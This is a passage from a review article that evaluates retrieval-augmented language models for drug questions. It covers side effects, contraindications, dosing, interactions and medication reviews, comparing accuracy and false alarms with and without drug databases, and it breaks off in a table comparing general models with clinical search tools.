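Retrieval helped most with values that no model is likely to have memorised. One question was how many reports of nausea the FDA's adverse-event collection holds for atenolol, a blood-pressure drug. The reference answer is 7,618. DrugClaw gave 7,619, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to a data update during the day, and GPT-5 replied that it did not know. Across the 688 questions about a specific value, DrugClaw scored up to 0.67 and GPT-5 scored 0.34. GPT-5 did better on yes-or-no questions, with 0.51 against 0.39 for the better version of DrugClaw, and on questions that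 combine indications from several sources, with 0.92 against 0.68. These scores also leave out the unreadable verdicts.

Access to the sources did not by itself raise accuracy. ToolUniverse, a system that gave the same GPT-5-mini 108 tools, refused 88% of the questions and scored 0.146, less than the model scored without tools. Another system, DeepEvidence, answered the atenolol question with 5,016,555, the number of nausea reports for all drugs combined.

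### Side effects and contraindications

Lookup can be almost perfect when answering a question only requires checking whether a table contains a particular row. SIDER, the Side Effect Resource, is a table of drugs and their recorded side effects. Its fourth version, described in *The SIDER database of drugs and side effects* (Kuhn, Letunic and colleagues, 2015), contains 140,064 drug and side-effect pairs, covering 1,430 drugs and 5,880 side effects.

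Nygren, Avci and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-based Architectures for Drug Side Effect Retrieval in LLMs*, connected a small Llama model to the SIDER table and tested it on 19,520 combinations of a drug and a side effect. They stored SIDER as a graph that links each drug to its side effects. A later version, *RAG-based architectures for drug side effect retrieval using compact LLMs*, reports 99.96% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.95% for a Qwen model of similar size, or eight to ten errors in the whole test. For the reverse question, which drugs have a given side effect, the graph returned exactly the right set every time in about 0.09 seconds. Retrieval from text was nearly as accurate but took 83 seconds.

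Such a score shows that the lookup works. It is much weaker evidence about side effects, because SIDER is also the answer key. Its 140,064 pairs of drugs and reactions are under 2% of the 8.4 million possible, and the key treats any missing pair as a "no", even if the side effect came to light after the curators finished.

Questions about contraindications are harder. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini with records from South Korea's Drug Utilization Review, an official source on medicines to avoid in pregnancy, at certain ages or in combination. Each of these topics had 100 questions, half about contraindicated medicines and half about medicines that pharmacists had confirmed were not contraindicated. With retrieval, accuracy rose from 52% to 94% for pregnancy, from 50% to 92% for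 children and from 51% to 79% for combinations. The paper's abstract gives different figures with retrieval (87%, 94% and 89%), but the figures above match the paper's breakdown of individual answers.

The closed-book results are odder than they look. Bang and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines hits, false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A program that called every medicine contraindicated would be right about 50 medicines and wrong about 50 on each topic, and would miss no contraindications. Its accuracy would be 50% and its F1 score 0.67 (100/150). Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini got exactly these scores for children and came within two points of them for pregnancy and combinations. Its scores imply that it missed at most one of the 150 contraindications and wrongly flagged nearly all the other medicines.

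With retrieval, false alarms fell to 5, which made the system far more useful, since a model that warns about everything can't help anyone choose a medicine. But misses, where the system cleared a medicine or combination that the official source rules out, rose to 32, of which 21 were drug combinations. The closed-book model had almost never made this mistake. The records contain only contraindications, so a search that fails to find an entry looks the same as a search for a medicine that has none.

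### Answers marked by specialists

A few teams have had people grade the answers. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, built a system on LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference work on liver damage from medicines. Three liver specialists wrote 25 questions and scored the answers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which system had produced them.

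GPT-4o averaged 3.64 for accuracy without retrieval and 4.58 with passages from LiverTox. The gain was almost twice the half point that Rao and colleagues had decided beforehand would matter clinically. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, scored 3.78 with retrieval, about the same as GPT-4o without it.

They also told GPT-4o to rely on LiverTox without giving it any of the database's text. Its average score was 3.24, not significantly different from its score without the instruction. GPT-4o often began these answers with "According to the LiverTox database", as if it had looked them up, and then gave wrong details. For example, it rated the epilepsy drug phenytoin C on LiverTox's scale of how likely a drug is to cause liver injury. The correct rating is A, which means a well-known cause.

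The results for supplements and traditional medicines are similar. Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, built an assistant on Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's herb and supplement database. Reviewers who did not know which system they were marking judged the assistant correct in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 16 for the best of nine general-purpose models, all from 2023 or 2024. It did no better than the best of them on completeness (22 cases against 23).

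*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* compares a model's answers to 80 questions with and without a database. The mean accuracy score was 3.05 with the database and 2.02 without it, a difference of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.45). The scores with the database had a standard deviation of 1.88, so many individual answers were still poor.

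### Questions written from the answer key

Most of these tests take their questions from the same records that the system retrieves, which is a weakness. Someone who writes a question from a database row tends to reuse its wording, which makes the row easier to find. The row is also the reference answer, so a true statement missing from the row may get no credit or even count as an error.

In the LiverTox study, Rao and colleagues counted any statement that was not in LiverTox as a hallucination, so a system that answered only from LiverTox passages could hardly fail. By that rule, the four models with retrieval produced no hallucinations in 100 answers, while GPT-4o without retrieval produced several in 50. One of these was a statement that long-term use of amiodarone, a heart drug, can lead to liver cancer. It counted as a hallucination because LiverTox does not support the link, whether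 or not the link is real.

Navarro, Mutz and colleagues (2025), in *RagPharma*, measured how shared wording between the questions and the retrieved text affects accuracy. Brazilian regulations require separate medicine leaflets for health professionals and patients, and the study always retrieved from the professional ones. Accuracy was markedly higher when the questions also came from the professional leaflets than when they came from the patient leaflets, so part of the apparent benefit of retrieval was an artefact of the test. With patient-leaflet questions, Mistral 7B still got 81% right, which the paper describes as a 60% improvement over models without retrieval. If that is a relative increase, the score without retrieval was about 51%.

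Using separate leaflets avoids shared wording, but the leaflets still share facts because they describe the same product. An error or omission in both would therefore go unnoticed. Detecting it requires questions from outside the records, such as exam questions. The table compares the two kinds of test, using the rough correction for DrugAudit's dropped answers.

| Study and model | Origin of the questions | Closed book | With retrieval | Share of errors removed |
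|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, average of ten models | The FDA labels supplied to the models | 22% | 79% (right passage), 53% (whole label) | 74%, 39% |
| Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | The Korean records, plus medicines cleared by pharmacists | 51% | 88% | 76% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, simpler version | Database rows | 0.27 | about 0.56 | about 40% |
| Navarro and colleagues, Mistral 7B | A separate leaflet for the same medicine | about 51% | 81% | about 60% |
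| Kazemzadeh and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Pharmacy exam preparation | 75% | 84% | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, fuller version | Medical licensing exam | 88% | 92% | 31% |

The models differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough. Retrieval removed about a third of the errors on exam questions and up to three-quarters on questions written from the records. Part of that difference is probably because the second set of questions shares wording with the records and has an answer key that favors retrieval.

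The type of question is also part of the explanation, because exams test more than factual knowledge. Kazemzadeh and colleagues found that closed-book models failed to recall standard formulas, mismatched units and made arithmetic errors. A drug record would not prevent most of these errors.

A good reply to the objection is that a pharmacist who opens the label to check a warning is doing what the retrieval system does, and nobody would call that cheating. Clinicians need the facts in these records, and the closed-book scores show how often models lack them. Asking for phenytoin's letter A is highly circular, since the letter exists only in LiverTox, but a doctor who wrongly reads that phenytoin is an unlikely cause of liver injury may keep giving it to a patient whose liver it is damaging.

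This reply suits *FDARxBench*, where FDA reviewers helped decide which questions were worth asking. It is weaker for DrugAudit, where 508 of the questions come from the adverse-event reports, since few clinicians need to know, for example, how many reports of nausea there are for atenolol.

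## Does it prevent invented doses and false interaction warnings?

Too high a dose can poison someone, and a false interaction warning can make a doctor withhold a useful medicine. If a system raises many false warnings, pharmacists learn to dismiss its warnings, including the true ones. In the most direct test so far, giving models the official text removed nearly all the wrong dosing advice and about half the invented interactions. It helped much less when a model had to decide whether a particular person could take a particular dose.

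### Package inserts at a Chinese hospital

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to review 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, issued in October and November 2025. The model ran in compressed form on the hospital's own server. Their database had 583 entries from official package inserts, divided into indications, dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions for special groups. Software matched the drug codes on each prescription to the database and added the matching entries to the prompt.

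The model reviewed every prescription twice, once with the inserts and once without. Two senior pharmacists then checked the problems it reported. They counted any assertion that contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance as a hallucination. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them.

Dosing and indication errors fell more than interaction errors. The 42 hallucinations comprised 19 pieces of wrong dosing advice, 7 false indications and 16 invented interactions. Dosing and indication errors together fell from 26 to 2, while interaction errors fell from 16 to 8. The model can copy the usual dose from one place in an insert, but it has to compare inserts to judge an interaction. Most of the 10 remaining errors occurred in prescriptions for more than two drugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model goes beyond the supplied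 text when information about several drugs overlaps.

Looking up the inserts removed the hallucinations from 33 prescriptions, left them in 9 and introduced one in only one other. This improvement did not come from the model raising far fewer problems, since it raised 101 without the inserts and 94 with them.

However, the study could measure only invented interactions, not missed ones, because none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction. The judges also looked only at problems the model reported, so they did not count false statements in its reasons for approving a prescription.

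A second part of the study tested whether the system helped pharmacists. Two junior pharmacists split the reviews so that each prescription was checked once with the model's alerts and once without. Without the alerts, they caught 34 of the 62 prescriptions that an expert panel judged inappropriate. With the alerts, they caught 61, and overall accuracy rose from 83% to 97%. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a similar advantage on 40 clinical vignettes containing 90 errors, where pharmacists using a model did better than pharmacists or the model alone. But the Chinese study didn't test pharmacists with the plain model, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from looking up the inserts.

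The pharmacists accepted 66 of the model's 77 alerts, or 86%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a low hallucination rate made the system trustworthy, but the pharmacists also accepted 5 of the 15 alerts that the panel had judged false. The panel reviewed those five again, no longer blind to the results, and decided that three were correct. That leaves 12 false alerts, but only 10 prescriptions had a hallucination, so at least two alerts were wrong for the patient without contradicting the insert or the guidance.

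False alarms would also be a bigger problem in most clinics. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and the model flagged all of those along with about 10% of the appropriate ones. If only 5% were inappropriate, the same model would raise 50 true alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 prescriptions, so about two in three alerts would be false.

### Interactions caught and false alarms raised

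Without a database, even a strong model can give too many interaction warnings. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025. They asked it to report only interactions that were major or that ruled the combination out, and it reported 726. UpToDate, a subscription reference that hospitals use to check interactions, listed no interaction for 349 of these and advised monitoring at most for another 297. The remaining 80 (11%) were as serious as the request specified. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advised considering a change of treatment.

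(The paper's headline specificity of 52% is not a false-alarm figure. It describes how well GPT-5 separated major interactions from forbidden ones in patients who had at least one of either.)

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, also found high sensitivity with many false positives in several interaction studies. Other models miss many interactions. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 250 lists of four to six drugs, each with one interacting pair, and had pharmacists check them. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma 27B and Llama 3 70B found the pair in 69% to 80% of the lists.

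A source can move both kinds of error, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Two measures separate them. Recall is the share of real interactions that the model catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are right. Together they give the number of false warnings for every 100 real interactions in the test:

false warnings = 100 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Barone, Laudante and colleagues (2025), in *DART*, tested three small open models on 100 cases, with and without summaries of the official Italian product information. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the summaries. The table applies the formula to their results.

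| Model | Caught per 100 real interactions, closed book | Caught with summaries | False warnings, closed book | False warnings with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 46 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 84 | 6 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 30 | 4 | 9 |

With the summaries in their input, all three models caught more interactions and raised more false warnings. The trade looks good for Llama, which caught 61 more real interactions and raised about 25 more false warnings. Mistral gained little, so having the facts in the input did not guarantee that a model used them. Barone and colleagues also ran the cases through the interaction checker on Drugs.com, a popular website. By the same formula, it caught 81 interactions and raised 35 false warnings. Established references disagree about which pairs interact, so whether some warnings in any of these studies count as false depends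 on which reference is used as the answer key.

Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini warned about nearly every pair of drugs. When Bang and colleagues gave it Korean drug records, it missed 21 of the 50 forbidden pairs. They attribute those misses to failed retrieval, which was more common when a question involved two drugs.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how often each model warns without retrieval. A model that rarely warns will warn more when it reads about interactions, and one that always warns will warn less when its search finds nothing. *ColdDDI* (2026) found extreme tendencies in models that judged pairs of drugs without any training on the task. Qwen2.5-14B answered yes to nearly every pair, so it caught at least 98% of the real interactions in all five variants of the test. Gemma 3 12B answered no to nearly every pair and caught almost none. Both did little better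 than chance overall.

There is little evidence on DrugBank itself. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a system that recommends medicines using short DrugBank summaries as evidence. In one patient's case, two safety interventions disappeared when the summaries were removed. The summaries clearly affected that recommendation, but one case can't show how often the system misses interactions or raises false alarms.

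DrugBank's format should suit the task better than a set of labels, because each interaction entry links two drugs. A list of *n* drugs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the eight drugs of a typical patient in the intensive-care study make 28. Blotske and colleagues point out that ordinary rule-based software is perfect at finding the interactions stored in its database. It can check all 28 pairs and pass the matches to a language model, which only has to explain them, whereas a model that receives eight separate labels has to compare the drugs itself.

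### Two more Tylenol at 2 a.m.

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, took the dose limits for Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen, from current US labels on DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's label site. The Extra Strength label allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and no more than six caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours.

Suppose someone took two caplets at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. and asks at 2 a.m. whether to take two more. There are three checks to make:

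- Single dose: 2 × 500 mg = 1,000 mg, which the label allows.
- Time since the last dose: 6 hours, which it also allows.
- Total in 24 hours: 4 × 1,000 mg = 4,000 mg, which is 1,000 mg over the limit.

The person should wait until 8 a.m., when the first dose is outside the 24-hour window and two more caplets will bring the total to exactly 3,000 mg.

A model could wrongly allow the extra dose because it recalls only the general daily maximum for acetaminophen, 4,000 mg, and not the lower limit on the product's label. Retrieving the label would correct that error. But a model could also have the label in its input, check the six-hour interval, and fail to add up the day's doses. Retrieving the label again wouldn't help then, because the model already has the fact and is misapplying it.

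The answer also depends on the product. Regular Strength tablets contain 325 mg each, and the limit is ten tablets, or 3,250 mg, in 24 hours. With these tablets, the same four doses total 2,600 mg, so the answer is yes. If the person wrote only "two Tylenol", a good assistant would have to ask which kind, and whether they had taken anything else containing acetaminophen, such as a cold remedy.

Kousar and colleagues built DoseBench, a set of 230 questions of this kind about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. Two annotators applied the label limits and marked 74 of the proposed doses as permitted, 114 as prohibited and 42 as undecidable, usually because the question left out essential information. Eight models answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted. In one condition the models received only the question. In another they also received a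 sheet of facts from the labels, so they didn't have to search for them. The table gives the results for four of the models without and with the sheet.

| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Undecidable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% → 57% | 48% → 40% | 10% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% → 65% | 25% → 26% | 17% → 29% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% → 66% | 23% → 29% | 69% → 33% |
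| GPT-5.6-terra | 55% → 67% | 15% → 15% | 79% → 67% |

The label facts made all eight models more accurate, by a median of 3.7 points. But the share of prohibited doses that a model approved, the most important measure of safety, rose for three models, fell for three and stayed the same for two. Six of the eight also became worse at identifying questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. GPT-5.4-mini identified 29 of these 42 questions without the label facts and 14 with them.

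Without the sheet of label facts, GPT-5.6-terra often answered that there wasn't enough information when there was. With the sheet, it got 126 of the 188 decidable questions right, up from 93, but it still approved 17 prohibited doses. The sheet made it more likely to give a definite answer, which helped on complete questions but hurt on incomplete ones.

Another condition replaced the label facts with a reminder to check the strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, 24-hour total and missing information. All eight models then approved fewer prohibited doses, with a median drop of 9.2 points, and recognised more undecidable questions. Some became too cautious to be useful. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 31%, slightly below what it would have scored by approving every dose.

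The sheet and the checklist together were safer than the sheet alone. Compared with having neither, seven of the eight models approved fewer prohibited doses, and seven were more accurate. GPT-5.6-terra recognised 76% of the undecidable questions, but it still approved 12% of the prohibited doses, even though the limits were in the prompt and the questions covered two of the best-known medicines in the world.

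One failure on DoseBench resembles the Tylenol example. A Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the daily total did not exceed 4,000 mg, even though each dose was twice the 1,000 mg the rules allow at once.

### Weight and kidney function

Prescription doses often depend on facts that no drug database contains. The kidneys remove many medicines from the blood, so a label may call for a lower dose when they work poorly. The usual measure is creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of a waste product each minute. For a man, the common Cockcroft–Gault formula is

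clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

and for a woman the result is multiplied by 0.85. *EHR-MCP* (2025), a test of models connected to hospital records, shows what the step requires. The model has to recognise that it needs age, sex, weight and creatinine, fetch the weight and the creatinine from the patient's record, choose the values closest to the right date and pass them to a calculator.

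Choosing the wrong creatinine value can double an estimate of kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes a 51-year-old man who weighs 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 at a clinic visit in July and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The correct estimate for that day uses the later value and is (89 × 49) / (72 × 2.0) = 30.3 mL/min, while the earlier value would give 60.6.

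Many dosing rules have a cut-off near the lower figure. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) includes a rule to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose clearance is below 30. The man in the worked case is too young for that rule. An older patient with a clearance of 30.3 would be just above the cut-off but could fall below it at a slightly lower weight, so a model can quote the rule correctly and still apply it to the wrong person.

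That mistake is common. The same paper tested 28 models on medication-safety rules, changing the patient's details so that a rule no longer applied. The models were better at applying rules than at withdrawing them, and they often kept a warning after stating that the condition behind it was absent. This is another source of false alarms, and a more complete drug database wouldn't remove it.

### Errors that no drug record would fix

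*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how medication errors divide between missing facts and misapplied facts. In the study, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, reviewed the coded records of 277 patients of the NHS, the UK's public health service, without any outside source. The model had to identify medication problems that needed action and propose what to do, and an experienced clinician graded the results.

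The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients. The researchers identified 178 separate failures, of which only 25 (14%) were factual errors. In three cases the model was wrong about the contents of Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, and once mistook the tablets for an opioid. In others it used thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines, or treated a cream as if it carried the same risk as a tablet. Normand and colleagues think automatic lookups in official UK sources could fix the errors about product contents.

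The other 153 failures were mistakes of judgement or context:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate |
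| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

In the ramipril case, the patient took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model recommended stopping the smaller one, even though its instructions included the fact that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose that no single product provides.

If a lookup removed 76% of the factual errors, matching the reduction in hallucinations at the Chinese hospital, it would fix about 19 of the 25, or 11% of all the failures. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and definitions, but even a lookup that fixed all 25 would leave 153 failures.

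The 14% is only a rough ceiling, though. It comes from one clinician, who saw the model's output before judging it, and from records without free-text notes, which might have supplied some of the missing context. The instructions also pushed the model towards decisive action, which probably added to the failures in the first row of the table. Facts and judgement are also hard to separate. The 51 failures in that row include several cases where the model did not notice that a patient on methotrexate was not also on folic acid, a supplement that reduces methotrexate's side effects. A database record that paired the two drugs might have prevented those failures.

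## When does retrieval add nothing, or make answers worse?

A record can't correct a model that already has the fact, but it can distract one. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right closed book, *c* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *c* − *a* · *s*

Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly without retrieval would gain 13.5 percentage points, but one that answers 93% correctly would lose about 0.7, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

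Some researchers argue that retrieval helps only with facts the model didn't learn in training. On that view, a public drug database adds little to a strong model, because the model was probably trained on the database's contents.

### Real drugs and invented ones

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this claim directly in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They used PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and a disease it treats). PrimeKG takes its drug-disease links from DrugCentral.

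Four OpenAI models answered MedQA licensing questions in three ways. In the first, they answered without retrieval. In the second, software found the graph entries closest in meaning to the question and added their immediate links to the prompt. In the third, GPT-4.1 matched the question's medical terms to names in the graph, wrote a database query, and revised it up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all four models, so weak models didn't score lower because they wrote bad queries.

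| Model | Alone | With nearby links | With written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

No model gained more than 1.4 percentage points from retrieval, and the largest loss was 3.4. If the set had 150 questions, as these percentages suggest, the largest gain was two questions and the largest loss was five. An eight-question pilot had shown a 25-point gain for the weakest model and a 12.5-point loss for the strongest, but this pattern did not appear in the larger run.

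The same pipeline then answered questions about invented drugs and diseases. Without the graph, the four models got 21% to 23% right, about the same as guessing among four options. With the graph, they got 99% to 100% right. A mixed test put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones into one graph. Every model scored 100% on the textbook facts with or without the graph. On the invented facts, the models scored 22% to 33% without the graph and 100% with it.

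The results on invented drugs show that all four models can use a record when it contains the answer. They are little evidence that graphs in particular help, because pasting the source text into the prompt worked just as well in a separate test (20% to 100%).

The MedQA result is harder to interpret. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that public facts are redundant because the models already know them. That could be true of GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.1-nano got 43 of the 150 questions wrong, and its score should have risen if the graph had contained what the model didn't know. The graph more likely lacked what those questions needed. MedQA typically describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment, so much of it depends on reasoning that no table of drugs and diseases contains. The written queries returned something 82% of the time, but not necessarily the fact needed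 to answer the question.

The margin of error, 4 to 7 points, could also hide a useful gain, such as the 3.6 points that DrugClaw added on MedQA questions mentioning a drug.

A model may not know a fact even if it is public. US drug labels are public, yet closed-book models failed most of the label questions in *FDARxBench*. For the mixed test, the researchers chose textbook facts that the models reliably know, so retrieval could not raise the score above 100%. Most facts about medicines probably lie between these extremes, either half-learned or known only for common drugs. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they did not test this middle range.

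They also build the graph engine used in the experiments, and their advice to connect models to private and recent data suits a company that sells such an engine. Their disappointing result on MedQA is more credible because they had a commercial incentive to find a gain.

### What a drug's name gives away

Language models can answer some questions about new drugs without retrieval, even though new drugs seem the obvious case for it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without retrieval, the models got about 84% right when asked which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options.

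Drug names explain much of this. The World Health Organization standardises the endings of generic names by type of drug, so "-penem" indicates an antibiotic and "-trelvir" an antiviral. A model can therefore match a "-penem" drug to a urinary infection and a "-trelvir" drug to COVID without having read about either. The models failed when the name didn't indicate what the drug treats. They chose pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, in only one of 12 attempts, while a plain database lookup got it right.

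Names may not be the whole explanation. Companies usually publish trials of a drug years before its approval, so the models' training data could have included information about some of the 13. Researchers can rule that out only by using fictional drugs.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drug names by joining made-up stems to real endings, such as "dimicillin", which ends like the penicillins. They asked ten models what each drug was, offering the definition that matched the ending, two unrelated definitions and the option "non-existent drug". The models consistently leaned towards the matching definition, and in this test the larger models did so more strongly than the 7B ones. When users' questions assumed that the drug existed, models often answered as if it did. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often accepted even names with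 a nonsense ending.

The same habit affects answers about real drugs. For 653 of them, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense and recorded the probability *p* that a model gave to the right definition. The share of the signal that comes from the ending alone is

ending score = (*p* with only the ending real − *p* with neither real) / (*p* with the real name − *p* with neither real)

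If the three probabilities were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, in order of first appearance, the score would be 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86. The ending was the dominant source for 120 of the 653 drugs in OLMo 3 7B and for 206 in Qwen2.5 7B. For another 384 drugs in OLMo and 250 in Qwen, the real name didn't reliably make the right definition more probable than a nonsense name did. These are small models, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model has learned a fact just because it has been published.

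The ending of a drug's name identifies its class, which is often enough to guess what the drug treats, but it is a poor guide to how the drug differs from others in its class. A model could guess from "-floxacin" that ciprofloxacin carries the myasthenia gravis warning, because all fluoroquinolones do. It couldn't guess that doctors must not combine ciprofloxacin with tizanidine, because levofloxacin has the same ending and no such contraindication. Mo and colleagues found mix-ups of this kind in answers from the model OLMo. It described antazoline, an antihistamine, as naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels, and attributed trials of other "-ciclib" drugs to the experimental drug seliciclib.

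Readers would have trouble spotting such guesses. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invented drug as real, it expressed doubt in only 1.8% of its answers, compared with 27% for OLMo and 34% for Meditron3. A high closed-book score on what new drugs are for is therefore weak grounds for skipping the lookup, particularly for questions about dose.

### When most of the passages are irrelevant

Retrieval can help when a model lacks knowledge, but only if the search finds the right text. Kim, Sohn and colleagues examined each step of this process in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a project led from Yale. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. They answered each question both without retrieved text and with the 16 passages that a medical search program ranked highest. Eighteen medical experts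 then made 80,502 annotations of the answers.

Only 22% of those passages were relevant, meaning they at least partly supported something a correct answer had to include. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The models then chose badly among the passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question.

With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama. This is good evidence that retrieval didn't help. It is weaker evidence that retrieval did harm, because GPT-4o's drop was a net 12 answers out of 200, the researchers used a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were false.

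The table helps to explain the failure. It gives the share of essential facts in the reference answers that each model's answers covered, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Was the fact in the retrieved passages? | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the model cited the passage | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Yes, but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
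| No | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Llama left out facts that it had included when working alone, apparently because the passages were about something else. (The first row flatters retrieval a little, since a model that cites a passage has usually used it.)

One error came when a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that as the standard single dose. Those studies were done for purposes such as testing whether products were equivalent, not to advise patients. The over-the-counter label starts at one 200 mg tablet and allows two if one doesn't work.

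Kim and colleagues searched research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and an educational reference called StatPearls, but no drug database. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer described the character. An exact lookup of ibuprofen in openFDA can't cause that kind of mix-up, and it would probably have returned the directions on the label. But it could still return too much text, and models do much worse with a whole label than with the right passage from it.

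Two additions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on their experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages, and they used the answering model's first attempt at an answer as a new search query. With both additions, Llama beat its score without retrieval by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and by up to 8.2 on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets and nothing on three others, where it had started between 86% and 93%. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages supplied, so a developer who fixed that number in advance should expect somewhat less. About 41% of the passages the filter kept were irrelevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones.

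Another study found little benefit from general medical text. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, gave passages from research abstracts, textbooks and two collections of consumer health questions to five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, including a set about medicines, the average score rarely changed by more than a point. But the score measured how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer, so it can miss a corrected dose.

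On multiple-choice questions, where marking is clearer, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.8% on MedMCQA to 75.9% at best with retrieval. The starting score is puzzling, since Kim and colleagues measured 52.8% for the same model on a sample of the same question set. The size of the loss deserves little weight until someone explains that gap.

### General models against clinical search tools

The best-known evidence against retrieval in medicine is a comparison of commercial products. In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues tested three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer doctors' questions from medical literature and reference works. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria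 written by physicians.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
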